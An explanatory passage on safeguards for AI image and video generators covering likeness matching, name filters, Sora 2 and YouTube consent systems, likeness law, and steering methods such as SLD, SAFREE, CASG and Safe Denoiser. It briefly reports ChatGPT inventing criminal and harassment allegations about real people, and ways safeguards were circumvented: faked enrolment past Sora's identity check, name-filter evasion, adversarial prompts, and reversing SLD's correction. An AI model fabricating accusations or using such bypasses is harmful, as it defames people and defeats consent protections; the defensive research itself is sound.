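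Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs of about 8.5 million people. At a fixed threshold, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. In the international photographs, they were generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also higher for women than for men. False non-match rates differed less, often by a factor below three. Some algorithms had much smaller differences, and several from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter.

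These differences matter more in a large search. If a group's false match rate is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, a search against a million members of that group would return ten false matches on average, and almost certainly at least one. A service that refused every matched picture would refuse far more requests for invented people who look like members of that group.

Voices are harder to tell apart. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker-recognition network from 2020, had an equal error rate of 0.87% on a standard test made from celebrity interviews. At one particular threshold, it wrongly accepted 0.87% of pairs from different speakers and wrongly rejected 0.87% of pairs from the same speaker. At that threshold, a search of a register of only 1,000 voices would have a more than 99.9% chance of a false match. Newer networks make fewer errors, and an operator could choose a stricter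 threshold, but searching a large register by voice alone still looks unwise. Hutiri and Ding found in 2022 that speaker recognition also worked less well for women and for people from outside the United States.

All these figures come from real photographs and recordings. A generated face may have slightly wrong proportions and still be recognisable to viewers, so an operator would need to remeasure the error rates on its own outputs.

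### Lookalikes and impersonators

A face matcher measures how similar two faces are, whereas courts ask whether viewers would recognise the person. The singer Ariana Grande sued the clothing company Forever 21 in 2019 over adverts featuring a model who, she said, looked "strikingly similar" to her. The model's clothes and hairstyle resembled those in one of Grande's music videos, but a face template contains little information about either.

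A matcher can also flag a likeness where a court would find none. Bariach and colleagues describe a case about a commercial in which a competitor of Nespresso used an actor who resembled George Clooney, the face of Nespresso. Israel's Supreme Court held that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness, because the commercial was ridiculing Nespresso. A matcher might still have flagged the actor.

Impersonators cause similar difficulties with voices. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a commercial. When she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. An American appeals court ruled in 1988 that Midler could sue. A voice matcher might correctly have classified the singer as somebody else, and a consent check would have found that this singer had agreed.

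A dispute over a ChatGPT voice called Sky raised the same problem in 2024. Scarlett Johansson, who had turned down an offer to voice the product, said Sky sounded eerily like her. OpenAI replied that the voice belonged to another actor and was not an imitation, but withdrew it.

A resemblance can also be accidental, especially when a model invents a face. The American NO FAKES bill includes a defence for this, but according to PRIA it applies only if the real person is not publicly recognised or the likeness has no commercial value. A company whose invented spokesman happened to look like a film star could not use it.

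### Name filters and namesakes

A name filter needs much less computation than a face matcher because it only looks for certain words, but it can also affect other people who share a listed name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would stop mid-answer and show an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain and David Faber.

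Some of these people had good reason to complain about ChatGPT. It had falsely described Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal, when he had helped to expose a bribery scandal. It had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, an American law professor. Blocking their names prevented ChatGPT from repeating these falsehoods, but also from saying anything true about them or about anyone else with the same name. A teacher with a pupil called David Faber, for example, could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

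OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and restored the name. While the other names remained blocked, users could also interfere with the product by using them. One researcher showed that a blocked name written faintly on a picture could stop ChatGPT from answering a question about the picture.

A filter could use more of the context to distinguish people who share a name, such as "David Faber, the CNBC presenter" and "David Faber, aged nine". But many prompts contain only the name, and a user can avoid the filter with a nickname or a phrase such as "the star of *Breaking Bad*".

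### People outside the register

A face or voice register protects only the people in it. Most people will never enrol with an image service, and many will not know that it exists. An operator can protect them by instead blocking every realistic face in an upload unless the person has enrolled and given permission. This requires detecting a face but not identifying it. But a user could not restore an old family photograph unless everybody in it had enrolled.

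Enrolment also creates privacy risks. To stop a company from generating their face, people have to give the company a scan of it. If the scan is stolen, they can't change their face as they would a password, and the company could later use the templates for another purpose. Bariach and colleagues note that detecting likenesses may require biometric data, even if the operator stores it as hashes.

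European data protection law gives special protection to biometric data that identifies people. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting face or voice templates, and lets people sue those that don't. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case over automatically tagging faces in photos, and in 2021 announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

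### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on 30 September 2025, together with a social app for sharing the results. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes an opt-in rule for using a person's likeness. A user who wanted to appear in videos recorded a "cameo", a short clip of their face and voice, and chose who could use it. OpenAI said it would block videos of all other real people, including public figures. It also restricted uploads of pictures showing realistic people and did not allow video uploads at launch.

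The rule depended on reliable enrolment. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported that it got past Sora's identity check within 24 hours with footage of well-known people. If an impostor enrols someone else's face, the service records consent from the wrong person.

OpenAI had a different rule for copyrighted characters. Shortly before the launch, it told film studios and talent agencies that their characters could appear unless they opted out. Users quickly filled the app with cartoon characters, and the studios objected. On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more detailed control, similar to the opt-in rule for people.

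The two rules were hard to keep separate. A realistic video of Walter White, the *Breaking Bad* character, also shows Bryan Cranston, the actor who played him. Cranston had not opted in, but his face and voice appeared in Sora videos soon after the launch, and he contacted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, OpenAI, Cranston, the union and several talent agencies issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards against copying the voices and likenesses of people who had not opted in.

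Category filters also checked Sora's prompts, video frames and sound. OpenAI tested them on videos that an unprotected version of the model had made from thousands of adversarial prompts.

| Content | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content with a likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
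| Political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

The filters made fewer mistakes of both kinds on sexual content when it involved a real person's likeness. But the table has no row for harmless videos that show real people without their consent. Many of the videos of Cranston would have passed all six category tests, and the system card includes no estimate of how often Sora would fail to recognise someone who had not agreed to appear.

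Martin Luther King Jr. was easy to recognise in Sora's videos, but OpenAI had not decided whose permission it needed to show him, or whether it needed any. It had allowed videos of historical figures, and some users made crude or racist ones of King. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that OpenAI had paused videos of him while it improved its safeguards. OpenAI also let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask it to block those figures' likenesses.

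In December 2025, OpenAI and Disney announced an agreement that would let Sora users make videos with more than 200 Disney characters. It excluded actors' faces and voices, so here the companies treated permission to use a character as separate from permission to use its performer's likeness. In March 2026, less than six months after the Sora app's release, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the agreement with Disney ended too.

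### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube looks for faces in videos that people have already uploaded. In October 2025, after trials with talent agencies and well-known creators, it began offering likeness detection to members of its partner programme. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube then searches uploads for that face and shows the creator possible matches, which the creator can ask it to remove.

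YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, can block a matching file automatically on the owner's instructions, but a likeness match only starts a review. YouTube says it considers whether the video is realistic, whether it is labelled as artificial, and whether it is parody or satire. A face match does not show that a video is fake, and the likeness detection tool also found genuine clips of some creators.

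This design makes false matches less harmful than they would be in a generator. YouTube searches each upload against many enrolled people, but a creator can check a false match in a few moments, whereas a generator that acted on the same mistake would refuse a harmless request. However, people may watch and copy a harmful video before the creator sees it. At first, the tool also covered only faces, so it could miss a cloned voice over unrelated pictures.

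In 2026, YouTube extended the tool beyond its own creators, first to a trial group of politicians, officials and journalists and then to entertainers. Politicians make the review harder because they are often targets of both deception and satire, and they have an interest in calling satire deception.

### Likeness rights in December 2026

In the United States, protection for likenesses still comes mainly from state law. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman (2026) explains that no federal law generally protects a person's name, image or likeness, although the Take It Down Act covers intimate images. About half the states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. This right helps the actor in the coffee advert more than a private individual whose neighbour shares an embarrassing fake without making money from it. The United Kingdom has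 no general right of publicity, but a celebrity can sue for "passing off" if an advert falsely suggests an endorsement.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended the state's existing protection to voices, including simulated ones. It also allows lawsuits against those who distribute a tool whose main purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without permission.

The U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), the NO FAKES bill introduced in May 2026, would give everyone a national right over their likeness. A living adult could license their likeness for up to ten years at a time, in a written licence that describes the intended uses reasonably specifically. A child's licence would be limited to five years and need a court's approval. An operator would therefore have a document to check, but the check would not be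 simple, because an authorised replica could stay in use after the licence ended if that was consistent with the licence's terms.

The bill treats general-purpose generators leniently. A company would be liable for offering a tool only if the tool was primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. Otherwise, liability would fall mainly on those who publish a replica when they know it is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out.

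A website that hosts users' uploads would have to remove a replica after receiving a valid notice, and then remove later uploads with the same digital fingerprint. The bill requires the fingerprint to be so specific that a false match is practically impossible. Although the notice concerns a person, the website would search for copies of a particular file, so a new fake of the same person would need a new notice.

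The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version on 18 June, unanimously according to S&P Global (2026). The bill has not become law because Senator Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor in September. If it passes, it will override future state laws on digital replicas, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*.

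Denmark has moved more slowly than its government planned. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that a bill reached parliament in October 2026, more than a year after a broad political agreement on the subject. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, wants technology companies to remove illegal deepfakes quickly and hopes the law will take effect at New Year. Somebody had turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent.

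The rules for dead people differ widely.

| Law or bill | Protection after death |
|---|---|
| Tennessee | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues |
| New York | 40 years |
| California | 70 years |
| NO FAKES bill | 10 years, renewable for five years at a time while the likeness is in authorised public use, up to 70 years |
| Danish draft of 2025 | 50 years |

In 1982, Georgia's highest court ruled that the right of publicity survives death, in a case about plastic busts of King that a company was selling without permission. An image service with users worldwide would need to know when a person died, which law applies and who now holds the rights. Heirs may disagree, and the dead person may never have said what they wanted.

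### Exceptions and the free-speech objection

Most likeness laws have exceptions for journalism and satire. The NO FAKES bill exempts replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage if the replica is the subject of the coverage or materially relevant to it. It also exempts commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and "fleeting or negligible" appearances. Documentaries and biographical works are exempt unless they give the false impression that the person really took part. Denmark's bill permits satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others.

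Critics argue that such lists are too narrow. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the American bill protects only certain kinds of expression, whereas the First Amendment protects all speech outside recognised exceptions. The bill also requires news and satire to be "bona fide", and satire to be consistent with the public interest. People who are satirised will often dispute both. Senator Peter Welch supported the bill by citing an AI-generated advert attacking a member of Congress from Vermont, which he said was not satire. The free-speech group FIRE argued that the Constitution protects almost all the replicas that an earlier version of the bill would have banned.

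Supporters of the bill, including the recording industry's trade association, the RIAA, reply that it expressly protects uses such as news reporting and satire (RIAA, *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*). A satirist who was sued could rely on these exceptions and on the First Amendment, which no Act of Congress can override.

This reply is stronger for cases that reach a court than for decisions by websites. Cato points out that a website could owe $25,000 for each work if it acted in good faith and up to $750,000 if it did not, but would risk little by removing a lawful parody. Few websites could afford to investigate every notice, so many would probably remove whatever people complained about. Cato cites studies of the similar system for copyright, which estimate that between 5% and 70% of notices are false or improper.

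The sponsors tried to address this problem in their 2026 version, which lets users challenge a removal by sending a counter-notice. PRIA reports that anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000. But the user would need a notary to witness the counter-notice, and the website could still refuse to restore the video. Under the U.S. Senate text, a website that chose to restore it would have to wait at least 14 days. A candidate could therefore get a lawful parody removed a week before an election and keep it offline until after the vote.

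Cato also objects that a person who believed a post violated their rights could get a court clerk to issue a subpoena for an anonymous user's identity, without a judge weighing the claim. This could expose a whistleblower or a government critic, even if the post turned out to be lawful.

Some of Cato's other criticisms are less convincing. It warns that anyone in a photograph could shut down a tool that animates old pictures, but the bill, at least as introduced, covers tools designed to replicate specifically identified people, and a general photo animator does not obviously fit that description. Cato also argues that existing laws deal with the real harms. But in a state without a right of publicity, those laws may offer a victim little protection against a fake that is humiliating but not sexual, fraudulent or defamatory.

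## Steering generation away from named harms

Operators mostly use detectors and consent checks to decide whether to accept or refuse a request. They can also accept the request and change the picture while the program generates it. Unless the picture is memorized, someone has to specify what the program should avoid, and the simplest way is to name it in words.

### Guidance and negative prompts

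Steering with words builds on classifier-free guidance, the standard way of making a picture follow its prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to predict noise both with and without a caption, by deleting the caption from a random share of the training examples. During generation, the program combines the two predictions, ε_c with the prompt and ε_∅ without it, using the formula given earlier:

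ε_∅ + w(ε_c − ε_∅).

Bayes' rule explains why this works. For a noisy picture z and a caption c, the ratio p(z | c)/p(z) is proportional to p(c | z), the probability that the caption fits the picture. If the network's predictions were exact, subtracting ε_c − ε_∅ from the picture would move it in the direction in which log p(c | z) rises fastest, so the generator would act as its own classifier. Real predictions are inexact, and Ho and Salimans caution that the difference need not match any actual classifier. Stronger guidance generally gives better but less varied pictures.

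An operator can use the same arithmetic to push a picture away from something. The usual method is a negative prompt, which replaces ε_∅ with the prediction for unwanted words such as "nudity". Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal Guidance* that weighting the negative prompt too heavily causes visual flaws or makes the picture drift from the user's prompt, while weighting it too lightly fails against adversarial prompts. Their method estimates at each step how strongly the unwanted concept is present, then makes the smallest correction that brings it down to a target level.

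### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keep ordinary guidance and add a third prediction, ε_S, for a list of harmful words. Their method, SLD, computes

ε_∅ + w(ε_c − ε_∅ − γ), with γ = μ(ε_S − ε_∅).

A noise prediction is a list of numbers, and μ has a separate value for each. Where ε_c exceeds ε_S by at least a threshold λ, μ is 0 and SLD changes nothing. Elsewhere, μ is s·|ε_c − ε_S|, capped at 1, where s sets the strength. SLD normally skips the first few steps so that the composition can form. It also uses momentum to strengthen corrections that keep pointing the same way.

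The default list has 20 entries, including "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "theft", and an operator can add or delete entries without retraining. The method has four strength settings. In the researchers' examples, the medium setting turned nudes into people in bikinis, and the stronger ones added more clothing, such as a dress. The weakest may leave nudity in oil paintings, which could suit an adult artist but not a child.

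To test SLD, the researchers collected I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that people had used with Stable Diffusion. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic, yet two image classifiers rated 39% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 as inappropriate. A negative prompt reduced this to 18%, while SLD reduced it to 29% at its weakest setting and 9% at its strongest. The researchers think most of the remaining 9% were false alarms.

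SLD also reduced nudity in images from prompts that did not ask for it. The prompt "japanese body" produced nudes more than 75% of the time, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. With SLD's strong setting, these figures fell to 12% and about 9%, respectively.

SLD works only if the model has learned what the harmful words mean. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate material from the training data. In their tests, SLD and category filtering worked better together than either did alone, even though this advice seems to conflict with filtering. They also warn that someone could reverse the sign of the correction to make the model generate mostly inappropriate pictures.

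### SAFREE

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, edit the prompt's embedding instead of the noise prediction. Their program has four main steps:

1. Compute embeddings for a few phrases that describe the harm, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. All the weighted sums of these embeddings form a subspace, C.
2. Leave out each token of the prompt in turn, average the embeddings of the others, and measure how far this average lies from C. If leaving out a token puts the average more than 1% farther away than usual, flag that token.
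3. Replace each flagged token's embedding p with P_I(I − P_C)p. The factor I − P_C removes the part of p that lies in C. P_I then projects the result onto the space spanned by the prompt's own averages from step 2, so that the generator still receives something similar to the original prompt.
4. Use the edited embedding for more of the generation steps when the edit is large, and for fewer when it is small.

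SAFREE also weakens some coarse features of the image as it forms. In tests on five sets of prompts for nudity, it let through less nudity than SLD at its strongest setting. On the I2P set, for example, the rates were 3.4% for SAFREE and 11.5% for SLD. But on one adversarial set, SAFREE failed on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 83.7% for SLD and 95.7% for the unprotected model.

Yoon and colleagues also applied SAFREE to the video generator CogVideoX. The share of unsafe videos fell from 76% to 30% for sexual prompts, but only from 80% to 59% for violent ones.

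### When categories conflict

Operators usually want to prevent several harms at once, so they put all the harmful words in one list. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *When Safety Collides* that this can make steering much less effective. They ran 500 sexual prompts and 500 violent ones through Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing only the words that SLD steered away from. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were harmful, as measured by a nudity detector for the sexual prompts and a broader classifier for the violent ones.

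| Words given to SLD | Sexual prompts | Violence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (no steering) | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

Steering away from sexual content alone nearly eliminated nudity, but steering away from all seven categories at once left about 15 times as much. Using all seven weakened the safeguard less on violence prompts, where even steering away from words for other harms helped considerably, perhaps because violent scenes often also look hateful or criminal.

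The supplement to *When Safety Collides* repeats the experiment with other word lists, with SAFREE, and with a newer model. These are the results for sexual prompts:

| Setting | No steering | Sexual words | Hate words | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, default 20 keywords | 67.2 | 3.2 | 72.4 | 48.8 |
| SLD, 7 category names | 67.2 | 12.2 | 72.7 | 42.9 |
| SLD, 42 detailed keywords | 67.2 | 2.8 | 67.4 | 25.8 |
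| SAFREE | 67.2 | 32.6 | 72.6 | 63.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 18.2 |

The combined list did worse than the matching words in every setting. The evidence that hate words increase nudity is much weaker. The original rise was 5.2 points, or 26 pictures in 500. It almost disappears with the detailed keywords and reverses slightly on Stable Diffusion 3.

Xiang and colleagues give two causes. One is that the directions for different categories conflict, so steering away from hate can move a picture towards nudity. They computed a direction for each category at each step by subtracting the noise prediction for the prompt from the prediction for the category's words. They plotted these directions as arrows in three dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which data vary most. Some arrows overlapped and others pointed in opposite directions, and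 the pattern changed during generation.

These plots are suggestive at best, because they reduce thousands of numbers to three. The standard form of the analysis also subtracts the average direction first. If the researchers used it, some arrows would have to oppose each other, even if the original directions were broadly similar.

The other cause is that directions partly cancel when SLD combines them. The researchers measured how much of category k's direction g_k remained in the combined direction g_all. Their formula simplifies to

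⟨g_all, g_k⟩ / (‖g_all‖·‖g_k‖),

which is their cosine similarity, and is negative if they oppose each other. On sexual prompts, this ratio was notably low for the sexual direction, the one that mattered most.

Averaging would weaken each direction even if none opposed another. If seven directions were equally long and perpendicular, their average would contain only a seventh of each. But SLD gives the network all the words as one prompt instead of averaging their directions, and "nudity" may have little influence in a list of 20 entries. Either explanation suggests using only the relevant words.

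Evidence from text embeddings also suggests that harmful categories have little in common. Park and colleagues found that the subspaces for seven harmful categories overlapped about as little as those for unrelated harmless subjects, and much less than those for related groups of dog breeds. A subspace built from six of the categories covered the seventh poorly. Enlarging that subspace did not solve this, and it distorted harmless terms such as those for medical emergencies.

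### Choosing one category at each step

Xiang and colleagues' remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), uses one category's words at a time. At each step, the program computes ε_i − ε_∅ for every category i and compares it with the prompt's own direction, ε_c − ε_∅. It picks the category with the highest cosine similarity and runs SLD with only that category's words. When combined with SAFREE, CASG instead picks the category whose subspace contains the largest part of the prompt's embedding.

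The next table gives harmful output rates in per cent on four collections of prompts that cover several kinds of harm.

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 42.2 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 |
| SAFREE | 20.0 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 14.2 |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| SLD | 12.7 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 |

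CASG helped in every case, and the pictures for ordinary prompts were about as good as before. SLD did better than SAFREE here, but Yoon and colleagues found the opposite when they tested only nudity.

The largest improvement, from 25.2% to 9.8%, depends partly on the default word list. When the researchers replaced the words with synonyms, SLD alone fell to 14.8% and SLD with CASG scored 10.6%. An operator could therefore have got about two-thirds of the improvement by choosing better words. On I2P, there was little room for improvement if the classifiers' false-alarm rate was close to 9%, as Schramowski and colleagues estimated.

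A simpler alternative is to have a language model choose the category before generation starts. With GPT-4o, this gave 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench, close to CASG's result, but 20.1% on Unsafe Diffusion, worse than SLD alone. Xiang and colleagues blame ambiguous prompts and the inability to change the category during generation.

CASG needs an extra prediction for every category, so adding it to SLD with seven categories increased the time per picture from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds. Adding it to SAFREE took negligible extra time. CASG also never corrects two harms in the same step, which could be a problem for a scene of sexual violence.

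CALM, a method from Park and colleagues, can correct several categories of harm at once. It pairs each harmful phrase with a harmless counterpart. It moves a token's embedding only if the embedding is on the harmful side, and only as far as necessary. If the prompt is closer to the harmless phrases in every category, CALM leaves it unchanged.

### Attention in newer generators

Most of these tests used older versions of Stable Diffusion, in which the prompt influences the picture through separate cross-attention layers. Newer generators such as FLUX and Qwen-Image are diffusion transformers, which process the prompt's tokens and the picture together in the same layers. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AHV-D&S, a safeguard designed for these newer models.

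FLUX has 1,368 attention heads, each of which calculates how strongly every part of the picture draws on every token. Only a few heads matter for any one concept. In one example, blocking attention to the word "nude" in the most responsive 5% of heads removed the nudity, while blocking it in the least responsive 99% did not.

The researchers describe a token by the attention it receives in each head, which gives a list of 1,368 numbers called an attention head vector. They compute such vectors in advance for harmful concepts and for 100 harmless objects. During generation, the program gives each token the score

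cos(v, v_harm) − β·cos(v, v_safe),

where v is the token's vector, v_harm is a harmful concept's vector and v_safe is the closest harmless one. If the score is positive, the program reduces attention to that token in proportion. The factor β is normally 1, but lower in heads that respond strongly to the harm, so that the program can catch ambiguous words there.

The table shows how much harmful content remained on FLUX, as a percentage of what the unprotected model produced. For sexual content, the researchers counted exposed body parts, including bellies and armpits.

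| Method | Sexual | Blood | Horror | Weapons | Drugs | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5.8 |
| SAFREE | 90.1 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 7.9 |
| CASG | 79.3 | 75.2 | 82.4 | 94.2 | 79.4 | 47.8 |
| AHV-D&S | 45.9 | 33.4 | 52.3 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 8.2 |

The older methods transferred poorly to FLUX, although Zhang and colleagues had to adapt them themselves and may not have found their best settings. AHV-D&S did much better, even with blood, horror, weapons and drugs on its list at once, but it still left a lot of harmful content. Three people rated the pictures from sexual prompts for explicitness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average fell only from 3.70 to 2.39. On Qwen-Image, 38% of the sexual content remained.

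AHV-D&S also had lower rates than six other methods on four sets of adversarial prompts. But on one of these sets, whose prompts contain many explicit words, a list of banned words left 32.2% of the harmful content, while AHV-D&S left 69.2%. On the other three sets, the word list stopped almost nothing. An operator might therefore want to use both.

The researchers suppressed the style of one artist at a time, out of five: Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio. They used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched their prompts, and the unprotected model scored 26.50. With AHV-D&S, the score fell to 23.08 for the suppressed artist and 26.01 for the others, the widest gap of any method tested. SAFREE's scores were 23.40 and 25.40.

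The same procedure can thus suppress both a category and a style, but the evidence for styles is weaker. A CLIP score also falls if the picture loses its subject, so a lower score does not by itself show that the style was removed. Yoon and colleagues used a more direct test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, asking GPT-4o to identify the artist. SAFREE reduced correct answers for Van Gogh from 95% to 35%, and for other artists from 95% to 85%. Zhang and colleagues call all five styles copyright-protected, although the works of Van Gogh, Rembrandt and Caravaggio are out of copyright.

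### What words can specify

All these methods need words that the model already associates with the forbidden content, and categories meet this condition best. An operator can type "gore" and start steering at once, but what counts as gore then depends on the model's associations. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that what a model associates with inappropriate content may reflect the attitudes of the groups represented in its training data.

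Steering away from a famous actor's name should also work, because the model has linked the name to a face. It could even work better than a name filter when a user describes the actor without naming him, because SLD compares the model's predictions, which may be much the same with or without the name. The studies in this section did not test this. T2VSafetyBench includes prompts about public figures, but Xiang and colleagues scored the pictures with classifiers for nudity and other offensive content, so an inoffensive picture of a recognisable politician would have counted as safe.

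Steering away from a person's name does not protect someone the model has never learned to depict. It would push pictures away from whatever the model associates with the name, perhaps a nationality or an age group, but not away from that person's face.

Words are least suited to specifying a single photograph. A title may work if the photograph is famous and the model has memorized it. An untitled photograph of a woman with an umbrella in the rain has only a description, which fits thousands of other pictures. A more detailed description would fit fewer pictures, but it would still cover a new photograph of the same scene, which anyone is free to take.

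## Steering generation away from example images and texts

An operator who cannot describe an unwanted photograph can still give it to the program as an example of what to avoid. Kim and colleagues built Safe Denoiser to work from such examples. It treats every negation set the same way, so it is a direct test of whether one procedure can prevent item-level, category-level and person-level harms.

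### An exact correction

The ideal denoiser averages the clean pictures that could lie behind the current noisy one. Some of them are allowed and others are forbidden. If π is the probability that the clean picture is forbidden, the average splits into two parts:

E_data = (1 − π) · E_safe + π · E_unsafe.

Here E_data is the ordinary estimate, E_safe is the average over the allowed pictures alone, and E_unsafe is the average over the forbidden ones. Solving for E_safe gives the identity behind the method:

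E_safe = E_data + β · (E_data − E_unsafe), where β = π/(1 − π).

The correction moves the estimate away from the forbidden average. Its weight β is the odds that the clean picture is forbidden, so β is close to zero when a forbidden picture is unlikely and grows as one becomes more likely.

To check the formula, let each picture be a single number. The training data contain an allowed picture, 0, and a forbidden picture, 2, equally often, and the current noisy picture is 1. Both clean pictures are equally far from it, so π = 1/2, β = 1, and E_data is their average, 1. E_unsafe is 2. The corrected estimate is 1 + 1 · (1 − 2) = 0, which is the allowed picture.

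If the noisy picture is now 1.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the forbidden picture is about 2.72 times as likely as the allowed one. E_data rises to 1.46 and the weight to 2.72, so 1.46 + 2.72 · (1.46 − 2) is again 0, apart from rounding.

The result depends on using the correct weight. With the noisy picture at 1, half the correct weight gives 0.5, which is still partly forbidden, and twice the correct weight gives −1, which overshoots the allowed picture. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in a two-dimensional simulation, where halving the weight left some samples in the forbidden region and doubling it also pushed samples away from allowed data around that region.

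A program that used exact values at every step would generate only allowed pictures, in the same proportions as before. No real program can do this, because it would need a perfect network and a list of everything forbidden.

### What the program computes

Safe Denoiser approximates the identity as follows:

1. The network predicts the noise, and the program uses the prediction to compute E_data.
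2. The program measures how similar the noisy picture is to each of the N images in the negation set. It averages these images, giving the most similar ones the most weight, and uses the result as E_unsafe.
3. It takes the average of the N similarities and multiplies it by a constant, η, to get a stand-in for β. It sets this weight to zero outside a chosen range of steps. In text-to-image generation, it also does so when the average similarity is below a threshold.
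4. It applies the correction, adds the usual guidance towards the prompt, and moves to the next step.

The operator can combine this method with SLD or SAFREE, the word-based methods from the previous section, because they change a different part of the formula. Comparing the picture with 515 examples added about 0.02 seconds to a generation time of three or four seconds.

Each approximation weakens the guarantee differently. A finite negation set defines what counts as forbidden, so for nudity the program steers away from an average of 515 nudes rather than of all possible nudes. The set can be complete for individual works. If the only forbidden outputs are exact copies of N listed images, and each image is equally common in the training data, the theory requires exactly a weighted average of those N images.

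The constant η replaces a calculation that is too large to be practical. To find the true odds, the program would have to compare each noisy picture with all the allowed images, which may number in the billions. Without that comparison, it cannot determine whether a noisy picture resembles the forbidden images in particular or almost any image. Kim and colleagues therefore chose η by experiment, using 0.33 with SAFREE, 0.03 with SLD and 0.69 for one memorized portrait. They also varied how quickly similarity falls with distance. The procedure is the same for every harm, but an operator who adds a new kind may have to tune these settings again.

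In the text-to-image tests, the program corrects generation only during roughly the first 22% of the noise schedule. Kim and colleagues found that later corrections damage the picture, because an average of many forbidden images acts like noise when the network is working on details. Once the corrections stop, nothing prevents the remaining steps from moving the picture back towards a forbidden one.

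### Sparse repellency and Safety-Guided Flow

In 2025, Kirchhof and colleagues proposed a simpler method, sparse repellency (SPELL). It surrounds each protected image with a "shield" of radius r. If the estimate of the finished picture is at a distance d from a protected image, and d is less than r, the program pushes the estimate directly away by

α · (r − d),

where α sets the strength. With α = 1 and a single protected image, this moves the estimate exactly to the edge of the shield. Outside every shield, the program changes nothing. The rule closely matches the item-level definition of harm, with r in the role of the threshold δ.

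Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, put both methods into one framework. They define a quantity that grows as a picture becomes less similar to the negation set, and move the picture in the direction in which this quantity rises fastest. For a picture x and examples y₁ to y_N, that direction is proportional to

K · (x − Σ wᵢyᵢ),

where K is the average similarity to the examples and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, with more weight on the nearest examples. This has the same form as Safe Denoiser's correction, a similarity score times the difference between the estimate and an average of forbidden images. If x is the estimate of the finished picture, the two agree up to a scaling factor.

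The framework is less closely linked to sparse repellency (SPELL). For one protected image, it can match the strength of SPELL's push at any one distance inside the shield, but not at all distances at once. SPELL pushes hardest close to the protected image and stops at the edge of the shield. The framework's push is strongest at a certain distance and falls to zero at an exact match. This matters for protecting works because a program that relies on the framework's push could do almost nothing once the estimate has become a copy.

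Safety-Guided Flow includes a theorem that supports early guidance. The theorem uses a function h that is positive for allowed images and negative for forbidden ones. It assumes that, near the boundary between them, guidance always raises h and the model's own movement changes h at a rate no greater than a multiple of |h|. Under these assumptions, a push of a given size is more effective the earlier it is applied.

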